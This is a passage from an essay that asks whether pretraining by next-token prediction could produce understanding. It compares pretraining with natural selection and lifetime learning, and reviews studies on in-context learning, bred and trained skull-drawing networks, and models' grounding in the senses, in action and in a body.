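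Here gradient descent favoured the solution that generalises, contrary to what Sutton's claim suggests. He could reply that people chose the transformer because it tends to work. Raventós and colleagues suspect some implicit regularisation, meaning that the network and its training tend towards certain solutions without an explicit rule. The new shops were also new only in a limited sense, since their prices came from the same random distribution as the old ones, and nobody tested the network on a shop with a three-for-two offer.

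Later work has shown that the variety of training tasks matters as well as their number. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) treats each task as a point on a sphere and takes the training tasks from a cap around one pole. The transformers could solve tasks from the opposite side of the sphere only once the cap extended about 120 degrees from the pole (90 degrees would cover half the sphere). In the shop example, ten thousand shops that all sell cheap bread and expensive fish would be less useful than a more varied set.

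Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found the same switch in three settings, including one where the network predicts the colour of the next ball from an urn. They explain that training behaves as if it were balancing how well a solution fits the data against how complex the solution is. A memoriser fits the training tasks better, but it becomes more complex with every task it has to store. This tradeoff can also explain why, at intermediate levels of task diversity, a network may learn the general method first and then lose it to memorisation. With enough training, the better fit outweighs the extra complexity. The time this takes grows faster than the number of tasks.

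With enough variety, the reversal may never happen. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) proposes a critical level of diversity above which a transformer settles permanently on the general solution. With more than about 256 training tasks, its models could memorise only some of them, and extrapolation suggests that they would memorise none beyond about 5,000. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reproduces the basic contrast mathematically. Training loss always falls, but loss on new tasks rises when there are few training tasks and falls steadily when there are many. Variety may have a drawback for some learners. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares a feature learner, roughly a network that learns its own features, with a kernel learner, roughly a method whose features are fixed in advance. Greater diversity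 improved the kernel learner's results on new tasks but reduced its accuracy on the training tasks, while for the feature learner it mainly improved results on new tasks.

All of these experiments use artificial problems, and Raventós and colleagues caution that it isn't clear how to divide a language corpus into tasks or measure their diversity. A corpus may well be above the threshold for some subjects and below it for others. The Pledge of Allegiance appears many times in the same words, so memorising it is the best way to predict it. There are far too many different sums to memorise, so a model that learned to add would predict them better.

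## The search processes: natural selection, lifetime learning and gradient descent

The experiment with shops and receipts showed that an objective and data don't fully determine what training produces. So the value of evolution as a precedent depends partly on how evolution and pretraining search. People who compare them disagree about whether pretraining resembles the evolution of a species, the learning of a single animal, or some of each.

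### What pretraining corresponds to

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Alexander compares pretraining with a lifetime's learning. He treats evolution as an outer loop and the brain's learning by prediction as an inner loop. In an account he admits is simplified, a child learns to add partly because adding helps the child predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". For language models, he puts the AI companies, which design the learning algorithms for profit, in the outer loop and next-token prediction in the inner loop. Both inner loops build up knowledge, such as the fact that tigers pounce, and store it in strange low-level codes. Alexander compares the curve Claude uses to count characters to doughnut-shaped patterns that one team has described in brain cells that track location.

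The usual comparison takes reproduction from the outer loop and next-token prediction from the inner loop. Alexander admits that this confuses the two levels but keeps it because it is easier to teach. Matching the levels would also weaken the reply in some ways. Comparing the outer loops would pair reproduction with profit, but no critic argues that a model can't understand because its makers wanted money. Comparing the inner loops would pair predicting sensations with predicting tokens, which is much more relevant but relies on a disputed theory of the brain. The mismatched version relies only on natural selection, which is enough for the counterexample claim.

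*The Darwinian mind of the machine* (2026), by the linguists van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro, argues that pretraining is evolution, not learning. On this account, each gradient step is a small mutation, the pressure to predict text acts as selection, and the network's architecture is a "digital genome" that limits what can develop. The paper responds to a dispute over Noam Chomsky's view that children hear too little evidence to work out grammar unless much of it is innate. Dutch speakers, for example, can shorten "dat is goed" ("that is good") to "das goed", but they can't shorten "dat is" in "ik weet wat dat is" ("I know what that is"), and nobody teaches them the difference. Some researchers think language models refute Chomsky, because the models master such patterns without a built-in grammar. The paper replies that training a model is like the evolution of a species, so it reveals nothing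 about how a child acquires language.

The details of this account don't fit together very well. The essay defines evolution as blind variation and selection in populations across generations, but pretraining usually changes a single network in steps that an algorithm calculates. The essay also counts all possible settings of the weights as the population, although almost none of them ever exist and a biological population includes only organisms that do. Mutations change a genome, whereas gradient steps leave the architecture unchanged. If the architecture is the genome, changes to the weights look more like learning.

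Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro predict that if training has given models something like an innate grammar, the models should pick up a new human language from fairly little text but struggle with an invented language that breaks the rules of human grammar. That result would be interesting, but it wouldn't settle whether training is evolution, because an adult who had learned a dozen languages might do the same.

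Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, took a position in between in Patel's October 2025 interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He called pretraining "crappy evolution", a practical way to reach a starting point with a lot of built-in knowledge and intelligence. But he also said "we're not doing training by evolution". He argued that evolution must have some way of building in abilities, because a zebra can run after its mother within minutes of being born. He has no idea how to copy that process. Developers instead train models to imitate documents that people put on the internet.

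Patel objected that evolution supplies an algorithm for acquiring knowledge, not the knowledge itself. Karpathy replied that during pretraining a model picks up facts and, separately, develops small internal algorithms, including ones for learning from its prompt. He suspects that the facts hinder the model, and would like to remove most of them and keep what he calls the "cognitive core".

Both seem to be right. The network worked out a new shop's prices from the shop's receipts while its weights were fixed, so training had given it a way to learn, much as evolution gave animals brains that can learn. But a pretrained model can also name the capital of Peru, a fact that no genome contains and people have to learn. Pretraining produces an ability to learn, as evolution did, and stores facts, as a childhood does, so neither is an exact precedent for it. A child also starts with a brain that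 selection has already shaped, while a model starts with random weights.

### Blind variation and calculated steps

Mutations are blind, meaning that they are no more likely to occur when they would help. Soot on the trees changed which moths the birds ate, but it didn't make mutations for dark wings more likely to occur. Gradient descent, by contrast, calculates which way to move each weight before moving it. A critic might suspect that evolution was so inventive because its variation was blind, and that a process without blind variation would not achieve the same things.

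Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved that the two methods follow the same path on average in one simple case. Their procedure adds a small random number to every weight of a network. If this mutation doesn't raise the loss, the procedure keeps it. If it raises the loss by $\Delta L$, the procedure keeps it with probability $e^{-\beta\Delta L}$, where $\beta$ sets how strict the selection is, and otherwise restores the old weights. Then it tries another mutation. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the random numbers and is very small, the average change in a weight $w_i$ per step is

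$$\langle \Delta w_i \rangle = -\frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}$$

This is the rule for gradient descent with a step size of $\beta\sigma^2/2$.

For example, suppose that moving a weight down by 0.01 lowers the loss, so the procedure always keeps that mutation, while moving it up by 0.01 raises the loss enough that the procedure keeps only 90 percent of such mutations. The two mutations are equally likely, so the average movement is ½ × (−0.01) + ½ × 0.9 × 0.01 = −0.0005. On average, the weight moves in the direction that lowers the loss, even though the procedure never calculates a slope. It moves faster if the loss is more sensitive to the weight, because the procedure then rejects more of the harmful mutations.

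Whitelam and colleagues also checked the result in simulations. In one, a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 weights and biases learned to reproduce a sine wave. Individual runs with random mutations ended up scattered around the gradient descent solution, but the average of 100 runs nearly matched it. This simulation used the strictest form of selection, rejecting every mutation that raised the loss. Under this rule, the average still moves in the direction of gradient descent, but the length of the steps no longer depends on how steep the slope is.

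The proof has strict conditions, and the match is exact only as the mutations shrink towards zero. Larger mutations can still produce learning, but in a different way, and very large ones produce none in any reasonable time. The loss has to be a fixed function of the weights. The procedure also works on a single network, without crossing it with others or adding neurons, and Whitelam and colleagues say that more complicated kinds of evolution don't correspond to simple gradient descent. Natural selection breaks most of these conditions. A single mutation can disable a gene, sex shuffles genes between lineages, and a hawk's fitness depends on how many other hawks there are. The result therefore shows that blindness alone doesn't let selection reach solutions that gradient descent can't, but not that gradient descent can do whatever natural selection did.

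The correspondence applies to the direction of the search but not to its speed. In a network with $N$ weights, only about $1/\sqrt{N}$ of the length of a typical random step lies along the direction of steepest descent, or roughly one part in 265,000 for 70 billion weights. Calculating the gradient takes only a few times as much work as calculating the loss, so following it takes far less work than searching with random steps.

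In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich start from Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction. Following the philosopher of biology Godfrey-Smith, they treat processes as more or less Darwinian. A process is more Darwinian if copying is accurate but not perfect, if small changes usually have small effects on fitness, and if success depends on an individual's own features instead of luck. It is less Darwinian to the extent that traits spread between lineages or intelligent agents direct the variation or selection.

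In response to the worry that competition will breed selfish AI, Boudry and Friederich apply this to the development of AI systems over successive models, such as from GPT-4 to GPT-5. They compare current systems to domesticated animals, because people control which ones get copied. Engineers also borrow ideas from rival companies and redesign large parts at once, so even this process is only marginally Darwinian. Alexander's outer loop is the same process, so his analogy between AI companies and evolution is loose.

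By the same standards, gradient descent within one network is even less Darwinian. It has no population or reproduction, an algorithm directs every change, and people chose the objective. It most resembles natural selection in that small changes accumulate according to their effect on one quantity. The possibility claim, that understanding could have built up through small changes in both cases, relies on this resemblance.

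### Years, generations and gradient steps

Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro claim that a model goes through billions of updates in training, and more "generations" of selection than the entire history of life. They give no source, and the claim seems far off. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens in batches of about 3.2 million, or about 94,000 updates. At the same batch size, training on 15 trillion tokens would take fewer than five million updates. A lineage of bacteria that divided only once a day for three billion years would have gone through about a trillion generations.

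They also report an estimate from ChatGPT that reading GPT-3's training text would take a person 2,855 years without a break, or only about 115 human generations. At the same rate, reading the training text of a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would take over 140,000 years, which is within the range they give for the evolution of human language. But a person who read for that long would still be learning within one lifetime, not evolving.

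The table compares the scales. All of its figures are rough, and the estimates of computation could be wrong by several powers of ten.

| | Evolution of nervous systems | Human lifetime to age 30 | Pretraining a large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Over 500 million years | 30 years | Weeks or months |
| Steps | Hundreds of millions of generations or more | No obvious unit | About 10⁵ to 10⁷ gradient steps |
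| Where the result is stored | Genome, 0.8 GB in humans | About 10¹⁴ synapses | Weights, 140 GB for a 70-billion-weight model |
| Arithmetic operations | About 10⁴¹ | About 10²⁴ | About 5 × 10²⁶ for a large 2025 model |

The genome has 3.2 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters, which takes two bits to store, so the whole genome takes 6.4 billion bits, or 0.8 gigabytes. Patel's figure of three gigabytes in the interview is about what it would take to store each letter as a whole byte. A brain's wiring would take far more space to record. Naming one of 100 billion neurons takes about 37 bits, so a list of where each of 10¹⁴ synapses leads would take more than 400,000 gigabytes.

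The neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this mismatch the "genomic bottleneck" in 2019. Because the genome can't list the brain's connections, it must contain compact rules for growing them. Zador and others have suggested that the bottleneck may help, because compact rules are likely to work in many situations. He also thought that training a neural network does what evolution and learning together do for an animal, which is close to Karpathy's view.

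Training changes a model's weights directly, so pretraining has no bottleneck as narrow as the genome. But the weights are still small compared with the text. Patel calculates that the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3, Meta's 2024 model, has about 0.07 bits of storage for each token it was trained on. It can have memorised only a small part of that text word for word, and Karpathy compares what it retains to a "hazy recollection". It therefore has to predict most of the text from patterns that many passages share.

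Selection also accumulates information slowly. If half of all offspring survive to breed, and genes alone decide which half, selection amounts to one yes-or-no choice per generation, or one bit. The human line split from the chimpanzee line more than six million years ago, or about 250,000 generations. At one bit per generation, selection would have added some 31 kilobytes in that time, about the length of a magazine article. This limit applies to populations that don't mix their genes. The physicist David MacKay showed with a simple model that sexual reproduction can raise it to roughly the square root of the number of sites in the genome that affect fitness, in bits per generation. Still, the human and chimpanzee genomes have only about 35 million single-letter differences, which would fit in about nine megabytes, and most of them probably have little effect.

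The estimates of computation are the most speculative figures in the table. The researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated in 2020 that evolution took about 10⁴¹ operations, by multiplying a guess at how much all the nervous systems alive at one time compute, about 10²⁵ operations a second, by the time since the first neurons, about 10¹⁶ seconds. The figure for a lifetime assumes that a brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025, and some later models have probably used more. Pretraining takes hundreds of times as much computation as a human upbringing, but perhaps a hundred trillion times less than evolution.

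The amount of computation evolution used doesn't show how much is needed to produce the same results, so it doesn't show that pretraining is far too short. Most of evolution's computation took place in the nervous systems of worms and insects as they found food and mates, and none of it was aimed at producing understanding. Gradient descent computes a correction for every weight from every batch, and its training text already contains the results of human thinking. The human line also took only a quarter of a million generations to become much more intelligent than its chimpanzee-like ancestors, although those ancestors already had excellent brains and culture helped.

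A more efficient search also doesn't guarantee the same results. Gradient descent may very quickly reach a different kind of solution, one that predicts well without representing much. The estimate of 10⁴¹ operations may also understate the difficulty for a blind process, because we could only have made the estimate on a planet where the search succeeded.

### Bred skulls and trained skulls

Two searches may arrive at systems that behave identically but work differently inside. This is hard to study in language models, because nobody can check a model's response to every possible prompt. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, used networks simple enough to check completely. Each network draws a single picture. It takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and outputs a colour. Running it on every pixel produces the whole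 picture, and plotting one neuron's activity at every pixel shows what that neuron contributes.

Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and picked one or more favourites, and the site mutated the networks that generated them to make the next set. Mutations could change weights or add neurons and connections, so the networks started small and grew. Visitors could publish a picture for others to continue from, and one lineage produced a fairly good picture of a skull. Visitors didn't need a fixed goal, so someone breeding an egg could switch to breeding a teapot if the picture began to look like one.

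Kumar and colleagues trained another network by gradient descent to draw the same skull. They rewrote the Picbreeder network as a standard layered network that does the same calculation, replaced its weights with random ones, and trained it on the picture for 100,000 steps. The skull it draws looks identical to the Picbreeder network's.

The networks are very different inside. The bred network has left-right symmetry from its early layers onward, with separate neurons for the overall shape and for features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, nothing is symmetrical until the final layer, and many neurons show fine, patchy patterns that don't look like any part of a skull. Changing one weight in the bred network opens or closes the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink, whereas changing any weight in the trained network distorts the skull in a meaningless way. The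 results for a butterfly and an apple were similar, and the bred apple network has a weight that only swings the stem from side to side.

Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because it handles one regularity in several disconnected pieces, and entangled, because things that should be independent affect each other. They attribute the difference mainly to the order of discovery. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestry between iterations 20 and 36, long before anything looked like a skull, and later generations built on it. Gradient descent went fairly directly to the target and learned the two sides separately. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same problem, and note that GPT-3 could add up pencils and pens but not chickens and ducks, though GPT-4 could do both.

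People chose the pictures in the study, and people like symmetry, so the study is not a contest between natural selection and gradient descent. Boudry and Friederich would presumably call this human selection domestication. Kumar and colleagues also cite a 2011 experiment in which Woolley and Stanley used the same evolutionary algorithm without human breeders and gave it Picbreeder images as fixed targets. The resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the originals. This suggests that having a fixed target may matter more than whether the changes come from mutations or gradients.

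If so, the finding is still relevant to the possibility claim, because pretraining has a fixed target, while natural selection has none and may have needed that freedom. But natural selection has also produced many untidy designs. In mammals, one nerve from the brain to the larynx runs down into the chest, loops around a large artery and comes back up, a detour of several metres in a giraffe. So evolved brains may well contain fractured representations too. The fact that some people can do percentages in a shop but not in an exam suggests this.

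A more serious difficulty is that each trained network learned from only one picture. A single skull doesn't show whether its symmetry is a general rule about skulls or an accident, so training on it doesn't require a network to learn the rule. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might unify the representation, but they leave that experiment to future work. They reply that some subjects will always have few examples, especially at the frontiers of knowledge, and that the bred network came to represent symmetry without many skulls.

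Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network represents symmetry but spreads it over many neurons, so that looking at them one at a time would miss it. They plotted each layer's main patterns of joint activity instead of its individual neurons, and changed all the weights together in random directions. The bred skull still changed in sensible ways and the trained one still fell apart, which answers the question fairly well. It is less clear how typical the three pictures are, because they are some of the best known of the thousands of interesting images that Picbreeder users found.

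Two networks that draw the same skull can differ inside without affecting the picture, because their training covered every pixel. The difference appears only when somebody changes a network, for example by training it to draw the skull with its mouth open. A language model's training text, however, covers only a tiny fraction of the prompts that people might send. Two models with the same loss on that text could therefore differ as much inside as the two skull networks, and they could give different answers to a question unlike anything in the training text.

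## What a living body and action add

Every animal that understands anything also senses its surroundings, moves around in them and can die. A language model in pretraining receives only text and does none of these things. Some critics therefore think the comparison with evolution leaves out whatever made selection produce understanding. They argue that selection produced it only in living bodies because only living bodies had any use for it.

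The objection challenges the possibility claim, which assumes that prediction training has everything else that selection needed. It doesn't affect the counterexample claim, because humans understand things whether or not they needed bodies to develop that understanding.

A body puts an animal in sensory contact with the world, as when a deer smells smoke, and lets it act on the world and so learn what causes what. It also gives the animal a point of view, from which some things are close and others hidden, and a stake in its own survival. A system can have some of these without the others. For example, a security camera has sensory contact but can't act on what it records, and an oak can die but can't see a threat approaching. So a critic who says that models need a body should say which of these they lack and why understanding requires it.

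### The octopus on the cable

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) presents the best-known argument about sensory contact as a thought experiment. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, talk by telegraph through an undersea cable. A hyperintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and eventually learns to predict what each speaker will say. Then it cuts the cable and answers one speaker in place of the other.

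The octopus handles small talk well. When the islander reports that she has built a coconut catapult, it can get away with congratulating her, because her friend used to respond that way to similar news. But when a bear attacks and she grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them, the octopus can't help, because it has no idea what bears or sticks are. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on form (the marks or sounds of a language) has "a priori no way to learn meaning", which they take to be the relation between words and what speakers intend to communicate with them. The octopus's earlier replies seemed meaningful only because the islander made sense of them.

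The octopus has only two people's chat to learn from, whereas a language model's large corpus includes safety leaflets about bears, survivors' accounts of attacks and instructions for sharpening sticks. Current chatbots readily give sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller could fairly say that this advice is borrowed from people who have met bears. But because chatbots can give it, failure in the emergency no longer distinguishes a system trained on text from someone who understands.

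It is also odd to grant the octopus enormous intelligence but assume that it never works out what the messages are about. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that scientists use patterns they can observe to form hypotheses about things too small to see. A capable enough octopus could likewise form hypotheses about what kind of world produces the messages. They have no firm view on whether the octopus represents the catapult. The octopus carries information about the catapult, since it can predict what people will say about it, but the story leaves open whether the octopus has an internal state with the catapult's structure and uses that state to make its predictions.

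They also answer the complaint that nothing connects a model to the things it writes about. Cats cause people to write about cats, and that text shapes the model's internal states, so a causal chain runs from cats to the model. Most people's knowledge of Antarctica depends on a similar chain. But a chain also runs from cats to the books in a library, and the library understands nothing, so this reply only removes an obstacle. (Philosophers disagree about which causal chains can make an internal state be about something.)

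Bender and Koller's second example is a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. The model is given only the code, without a compiler or any examples of program output, and is then asked to run a program. It is hard to see how it could do this. But ordinary training text includes the output of many programs, so even if the argument about form is right for a corpus of code alone, it may not apply to the text used in practice.

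The octopus has a body, moves around, and can starve. It lacks only contact with the islands. So even if the story succeeds, it shows only that understanding particular things requires contact with them or with something similar, not that understanding requires a body.

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023), Chalmers argued that a thinker with no senses is possible in principle. It could reason about mathematics, its own existence and perhaps the world. The philosopher Avicenna had a similar idea in the eleventh century. He imagined a man created fully formed in mid-air, unable to see or touch anything, and held that the man would still know he existed. But Avicenna's man starts with an adult mind, so the example shows at most that thinking doesn't require current sensation. It leaves open how a mind could develop without any sensation, which is the question that matters for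 prediction training.

### Colour and direction from text

Colour is a good test case because it seems impossible to learn from text what red looks like, yet text contains a lot about how colours are related. People write that a sunset went from orange to pink, or that they can't tell navy from black. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues (2021) examined the vectors for colour words in text-only models and found that the distances between them partly matched the similarities people see between the colours. The match was better for warm colours than for cool ones.

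Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) tested GPT-3 on directions. As Goldstein and Levinstein describe the study, each prompt contained grids of zeros with a single 1, labelled with the 1's direction. With examples of only north and east, GPT-3 could still label grids where the 1 was to the south or west. It could also label grids of new sizes. In a similar test, the examples paired names for shades of red with RGB codes, which give the amounts of red, green and blue light in a colour. GPT-3 could then match names and codes for blues.

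GPT-3 might have memorised the colour codes, since many web pages list them next to colour names. Patel and Pavlick therefore also rotated the colour space, which changes the codes but preserves the distances between colours. They rotated the directions in the grids too. GPT-3 could hardly have memorised these new directions, but it quickly learned them from a few examples.

Chalmers suggests that text can convey this structure because the people who described colours and places could see them. The structure alone doesn't settle which colour is which, since consistently swapping all the colours could leave the relations between them much the same. But Patel and Pavlick's results suggest that once a model has the structure, a few examples may be enough to connect it to something else. In their tests, the model connected it to a list of numbers, which is still text, so the results don't show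 whether a few examples would work as well with real light.

### What people and models say about a flower

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared human and model ratings of about 4,442 concepts, from "flower" to "justice". The human ratings came from two existing collections. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on scales such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine they were. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experienced each thing through six senses, including sensations inside the body, and through actions of five body parts, such as the hands or mouth.

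Xu and colleagues gave nearly the same instructions to four models from 2023: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini. Their one change was to ask how much human beings experienced something through the senses or the body, because when they asked about the model's own experience, it answered that it had no body.

People disagree about such ratings too, so Xu and colleagues checked whether each model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other. On the seven scales that weren't about the senses or movement, they found no evidence that it did in 16 of 28 comparisons (four models on seven scales). The same was true of only 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement, and all six involved GPT-4.

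They also compared how the ratings arrange words relative to each other. Pasta and roses both smell strongly, but taking all the senses together, pasta is much more like noodles. If $r_{ak}$ is the rating of word $a$ on scale $k$, the distance between words $a$ and $b$ is

$$d(a,b)=\sqrt{\sum_k (r_{ak}-r_{bk})^2}$$

Xu and colleagues calculated the distance between every pair of words a person had rated, did the same with the model's ratings, and correlated the two sets of distances. The models matched people best on the scales unrelated to the senses or movement. The two OpenAI models did somewhat worse on the senses and much worse on movement, while the two Google models did about equally badly on both.

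GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, whereas GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text. If images helped, the improvement should be greatest on scales closely related to vision. In the human ratings, the correlation with vision is 0.69 for ease of imagining and 0.01 for taste. The strength of a scale's correlation with vision accounted for about 70 percent of the variation across scales in how much GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5, and about 26 percent for Gemini compared with PaLM. Touch was among the scales that benefited, which suggests that learning from one sense can help with another.

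These pairs of models also differed in many other ways, and Xu and colleagues call the analysis a pilot. In one of their own checks, DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only model, did about as well as GPT-4. More text or better training may therefore have produced some of the improvement that seems to come from images.

Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results on movement. One possibility is that people rarely describe their movements, such as which muscles they use to climb out of a bath, in which case more detailed descriptions would help. But knowledge of movement may instead depend on having a body that moves, and then better descriptions wouldn't be enough.

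Newer models do better at ratings but still differ from people. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on rating 751 nouns on 14 scales covering areas such as the senses, movement and emotion. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of about 0.76 with people's, compared with an expected maximum of about 0.89. Larger models generally did better.

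But when Chlapanis and colleagues gave the models 293 abstract nouns and asked for whatever properties or situations came to mind, the similarity mostly disappeared. The researchers sorted the answers into sensory and motor content, feelings and inner states, social content, and word associations. They correlated how often each word drew each kind of answer from models and from people. No model's correlation exceeded 0.37, against a ceiling of about 0.97, and bigger models did no better. The models gave more word associations and fewer feelings than people did. They gave about as much sensory and motor content as people, but often for different words.

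So the models apparently have much of the information but don't use it the way people do. Chlapanis and colleagues found internal features in Google's Gemma models that tracked some of these categories, and strengthening a feature made the model produce more answers in that category. The difference in use matters for the working sense of understanding, which requires using representations flexibly. Post-training may explain part of it, though, since developers train chatbots to answer in a rather impersonal, dictionary-like style. Both studies also measure resemblance to people. An intelligent octopus would presumably have very unusual associations with "justice", but that wouldn't prove it had failed to understand the word.

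### Learning by acting

Watching is often a poor way to find out what causes what. Suppose that 20 days out of 100 are stormy, and that a barometer reads low on 20 days, 16 of which turn out stormy. The chance of a storm given a low reading is 16/20, or 0.8. Pushing the needle down with a finger doesn't affect the weather, so the chance of a storm on a day when someone does that is still 0.2. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl,

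$$P(\text{storm}\mid\text{low})=0.8,\qquad P(\text{storm}\mid do(\text{low}))=0.2$$

where $do$ means that somebody set the needle instead of just reading it. Nobody could get the second number from the readings alone, because they would look the same if low needles caused storms.

In *Generating meaning* (2024), Giovanni Pezzulo and colleagues argue that this sort of intervention is essential to genuine understanding. Animals constantly test their models of the world because they have to predict what they will sense as a result of their own actions, whereas generative AI, in their view, learns passively from data. An animal can also act to make its predictions come true, which Seth describes in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* as a second way for the brain to reduce prediction error. For example, a person who expects to be warm but feels cold can put on a coat.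 During pretraining, a model can reduce its errors only by changing its predictions, because the text is already written.

A 1963 experiment by the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein shows how much acting can matter. They raised kittens in the dark, except for some hours in a striped drum. One kitten of each pair walked around the drum in a harness, and its movements carried the other kitten around in a small gondola, so both saw much the same things. The walkers learned to guide their movements by sight normally. The riders didn't put out their paws when someone lowered them towards a table, and they didn't avoid an apparent drop, though they recovered after a couple of days of moving about freely. These tests involve using vision to guide the body, so they don't show that the riders had learned nothing about what was in the drum.

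One reply to Pezzulo and colleagues is that text contains many descriptions of other people's interventions. If a story says that a boy pushed the barometer's needle down, the best estimate of the chance of rain later is 0.2, not 0.8. A model that has learned only that low readings precede storms will predict such text less well. People also learn many causal facts from others' accounts, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, without running a trial themselves.

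A learner with a body can choose its own experiments. A child who wonders whether a toy will float can drop it in the bath, whereas a model in pretraining has only the experiments that people wrote up. That makes passive learning slower and probably leaves some gaps, but it doesn't seem to make causal understanding impossible.

Models also no longer have to be passive. Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents that write a program, run tests and revise it when the tests fail. When developers train a model on such tasks, the results of its own actions affect its weights. This is a good reply on behalf of current AI systems, but anyone who makes it partly concedes the point about pretraining, because the acting happens outside pretraining.

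Next-token prediction can also train a model that has sensory input and controls a body. Google's PaLM-E combines a language model with camera images and a robot, which can fetch a bag of crisps from a counter on request. A later model, RT-2, represents the robot's movements as tokens, so it can learn them by predicting the next token in recordings of a robot at work. Its objective is the same as a chatbot's in pretraining, so objections about the body apply to training on text, not to next-token prediction. But a model trained on recordings of what a robot did is still learning passively, even if the recordings include every joint angle. Chalmers adds that virtual bodies in virtual worlds should count too, which would make active learning much easier to provide.

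### A place to look from

An animal's body always has a location, and the animal has to know where things are relative to it. A rat can't use a map of its burrow to find food without something like a marker for its own position. A text corpus has no single location of this kind, because it contains millions of people's points of view, and "here" may refer to a different place from one document to the next.

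The lack of a viewpoint may explain some errors, such as GPT-3.5's failure on the puzzle about the transparent bag of popcorn. Anyone who has looked through a plastic bag would be unlikely to make that mistake. However, a prompt that explains transparency can often prevent the model from making it.

Some knowledge, such as knowing that a cup is within reach, requires a point of view. It is much less clear that understanding how cups work requires one. An astronomer can understand the far side of the Moon without having been there, and someone on the phone can direct a lost friend through a city by imagining what the friend sees. Critics can rightly reply that both people learned about space by moving through it, but that reply concerns where understanding comes from rather than whether it requires a point of view.

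A text model does have one kind of location, though a very modest one. Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks its position in a line by counting characters, and breaking lines requires no other kind of location.

### Something to lose

In 1979, the philosopher John Haugeland complained that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn. Anthony Chemero (2023) makes the related argument that language models differ from human thinkers because people are embodied, social animals who live in material and social surroundings. This is a good reason not to treat a language model as a theory of the human mind, but it doesn't by itself show that the model lacks understanding. That would take a further argument that understanding requires caring about something.

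Seth gives the most developed account of why survival might matter. He starts from the theory that perception is the brain's best guess about what is causing its sensory signals. Some of these signals come from inside the body, and the brain predicts them mostly to control them. For example, blood pressure rises briefly when a person stands up, which prevents fainting. Seth suggests that brains may have evolved to predict because prediction helped keep bodies alive. The need to stay alive also extends to individual neurons, which, like all cells, constantly make and maintain their own parts.

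Seth says explicitly, however, that his positive arguments apply to consciousness rather than to brain functions in general. Nothing gets wet inside a computer that simulates a rainstorm, and Seth thinks a simulated brain may likewise lack experience. He thinks a sufficiently accurate simulation of intelligence may count as real intelligence, because intelligence is about what a system does. He allows that computers may be incapable of some forms of intelligence, and mentions in a footnote that genuine understanding might require a body. Anyone who cites Seth to argue that language models lack understanding therefore has to supply most of the argument themselves.

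Stakes are clearly not enough for understanding, since an oak has them. They are probably not necessary either, since a patient who no longer cares whether he lives can still follow a game of chess. The critic's best answer is that the patient learned chess, and everything else he knows, while he did care. Perhaps creatures with nothing at stake would never have begun to keep track of the world. That is plausible for animals, because tracking the world takes energy, which is wasted if the animal gains nothing from it. In pretraining, though, the prediction loss determines which changes to the weights are kept, whether or not the model has anything to lose.

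### What evolution needed and what understanding needs

Evolution almost certainly needed bodies to produce understanding, but it doesn't follow that understanding itself needs a body. Selection can favour understanding only if it changes what an organism does, and thereby how many offspring it leaves. If an animal could neither sense nor move, being intelligent would not help it leave more offspring. This reason doesn't apply to pretraining, where better internal processing can lower the loss directly by improving the predictions.

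The history of life can't show that understanding needs a body, because there are no organisms without bodies to compare. Every animal that flies under its own power flaps its wings, so for a long time flapping might have seemed necessary for flight.

The studies of colour, direction and word ratings bear on whether understanding needs a body because they examine systems without one, and they support a limited version of the claim that it does. Text seems to convey how colours are related and how pleasant or exciting people find things, but much less about how things feel, taste and move. Since understanding is always of some part of the world, a text-trained model could understand a lease fairly well and a somersault hardly at all. Xu and colleagues cite research in which people blind from birth represent colours much as sighted people do, so someone can evidently make up for a missing sense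 through language, but these people also have their other senses and a lifetime of moving around.

These studies don't show whether understanding could arise without bodies. The models learned from text by people who had smelled flowers and burned their fingers, so human bodily experience contributed to the results even if the models had no bodies themselves. To test whether understanding could arise without that contribution, researchers would need a large amount of text by authors who never had bodies, and the only candidates are other language models, which also learned from people.

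## Which distinctions accurate prediction forces a model to represent

Chalmers inferred that good predictors have world models because predicting what people write about the New York subway is much easier with a model of the subway. Psychologists and philosophers have disagreed for years about a similar claim, that animals with more accurate perceptions leave more offspring. Some of the mathematics from that dispute also applies to next-token prediction.

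### Fitness against truth

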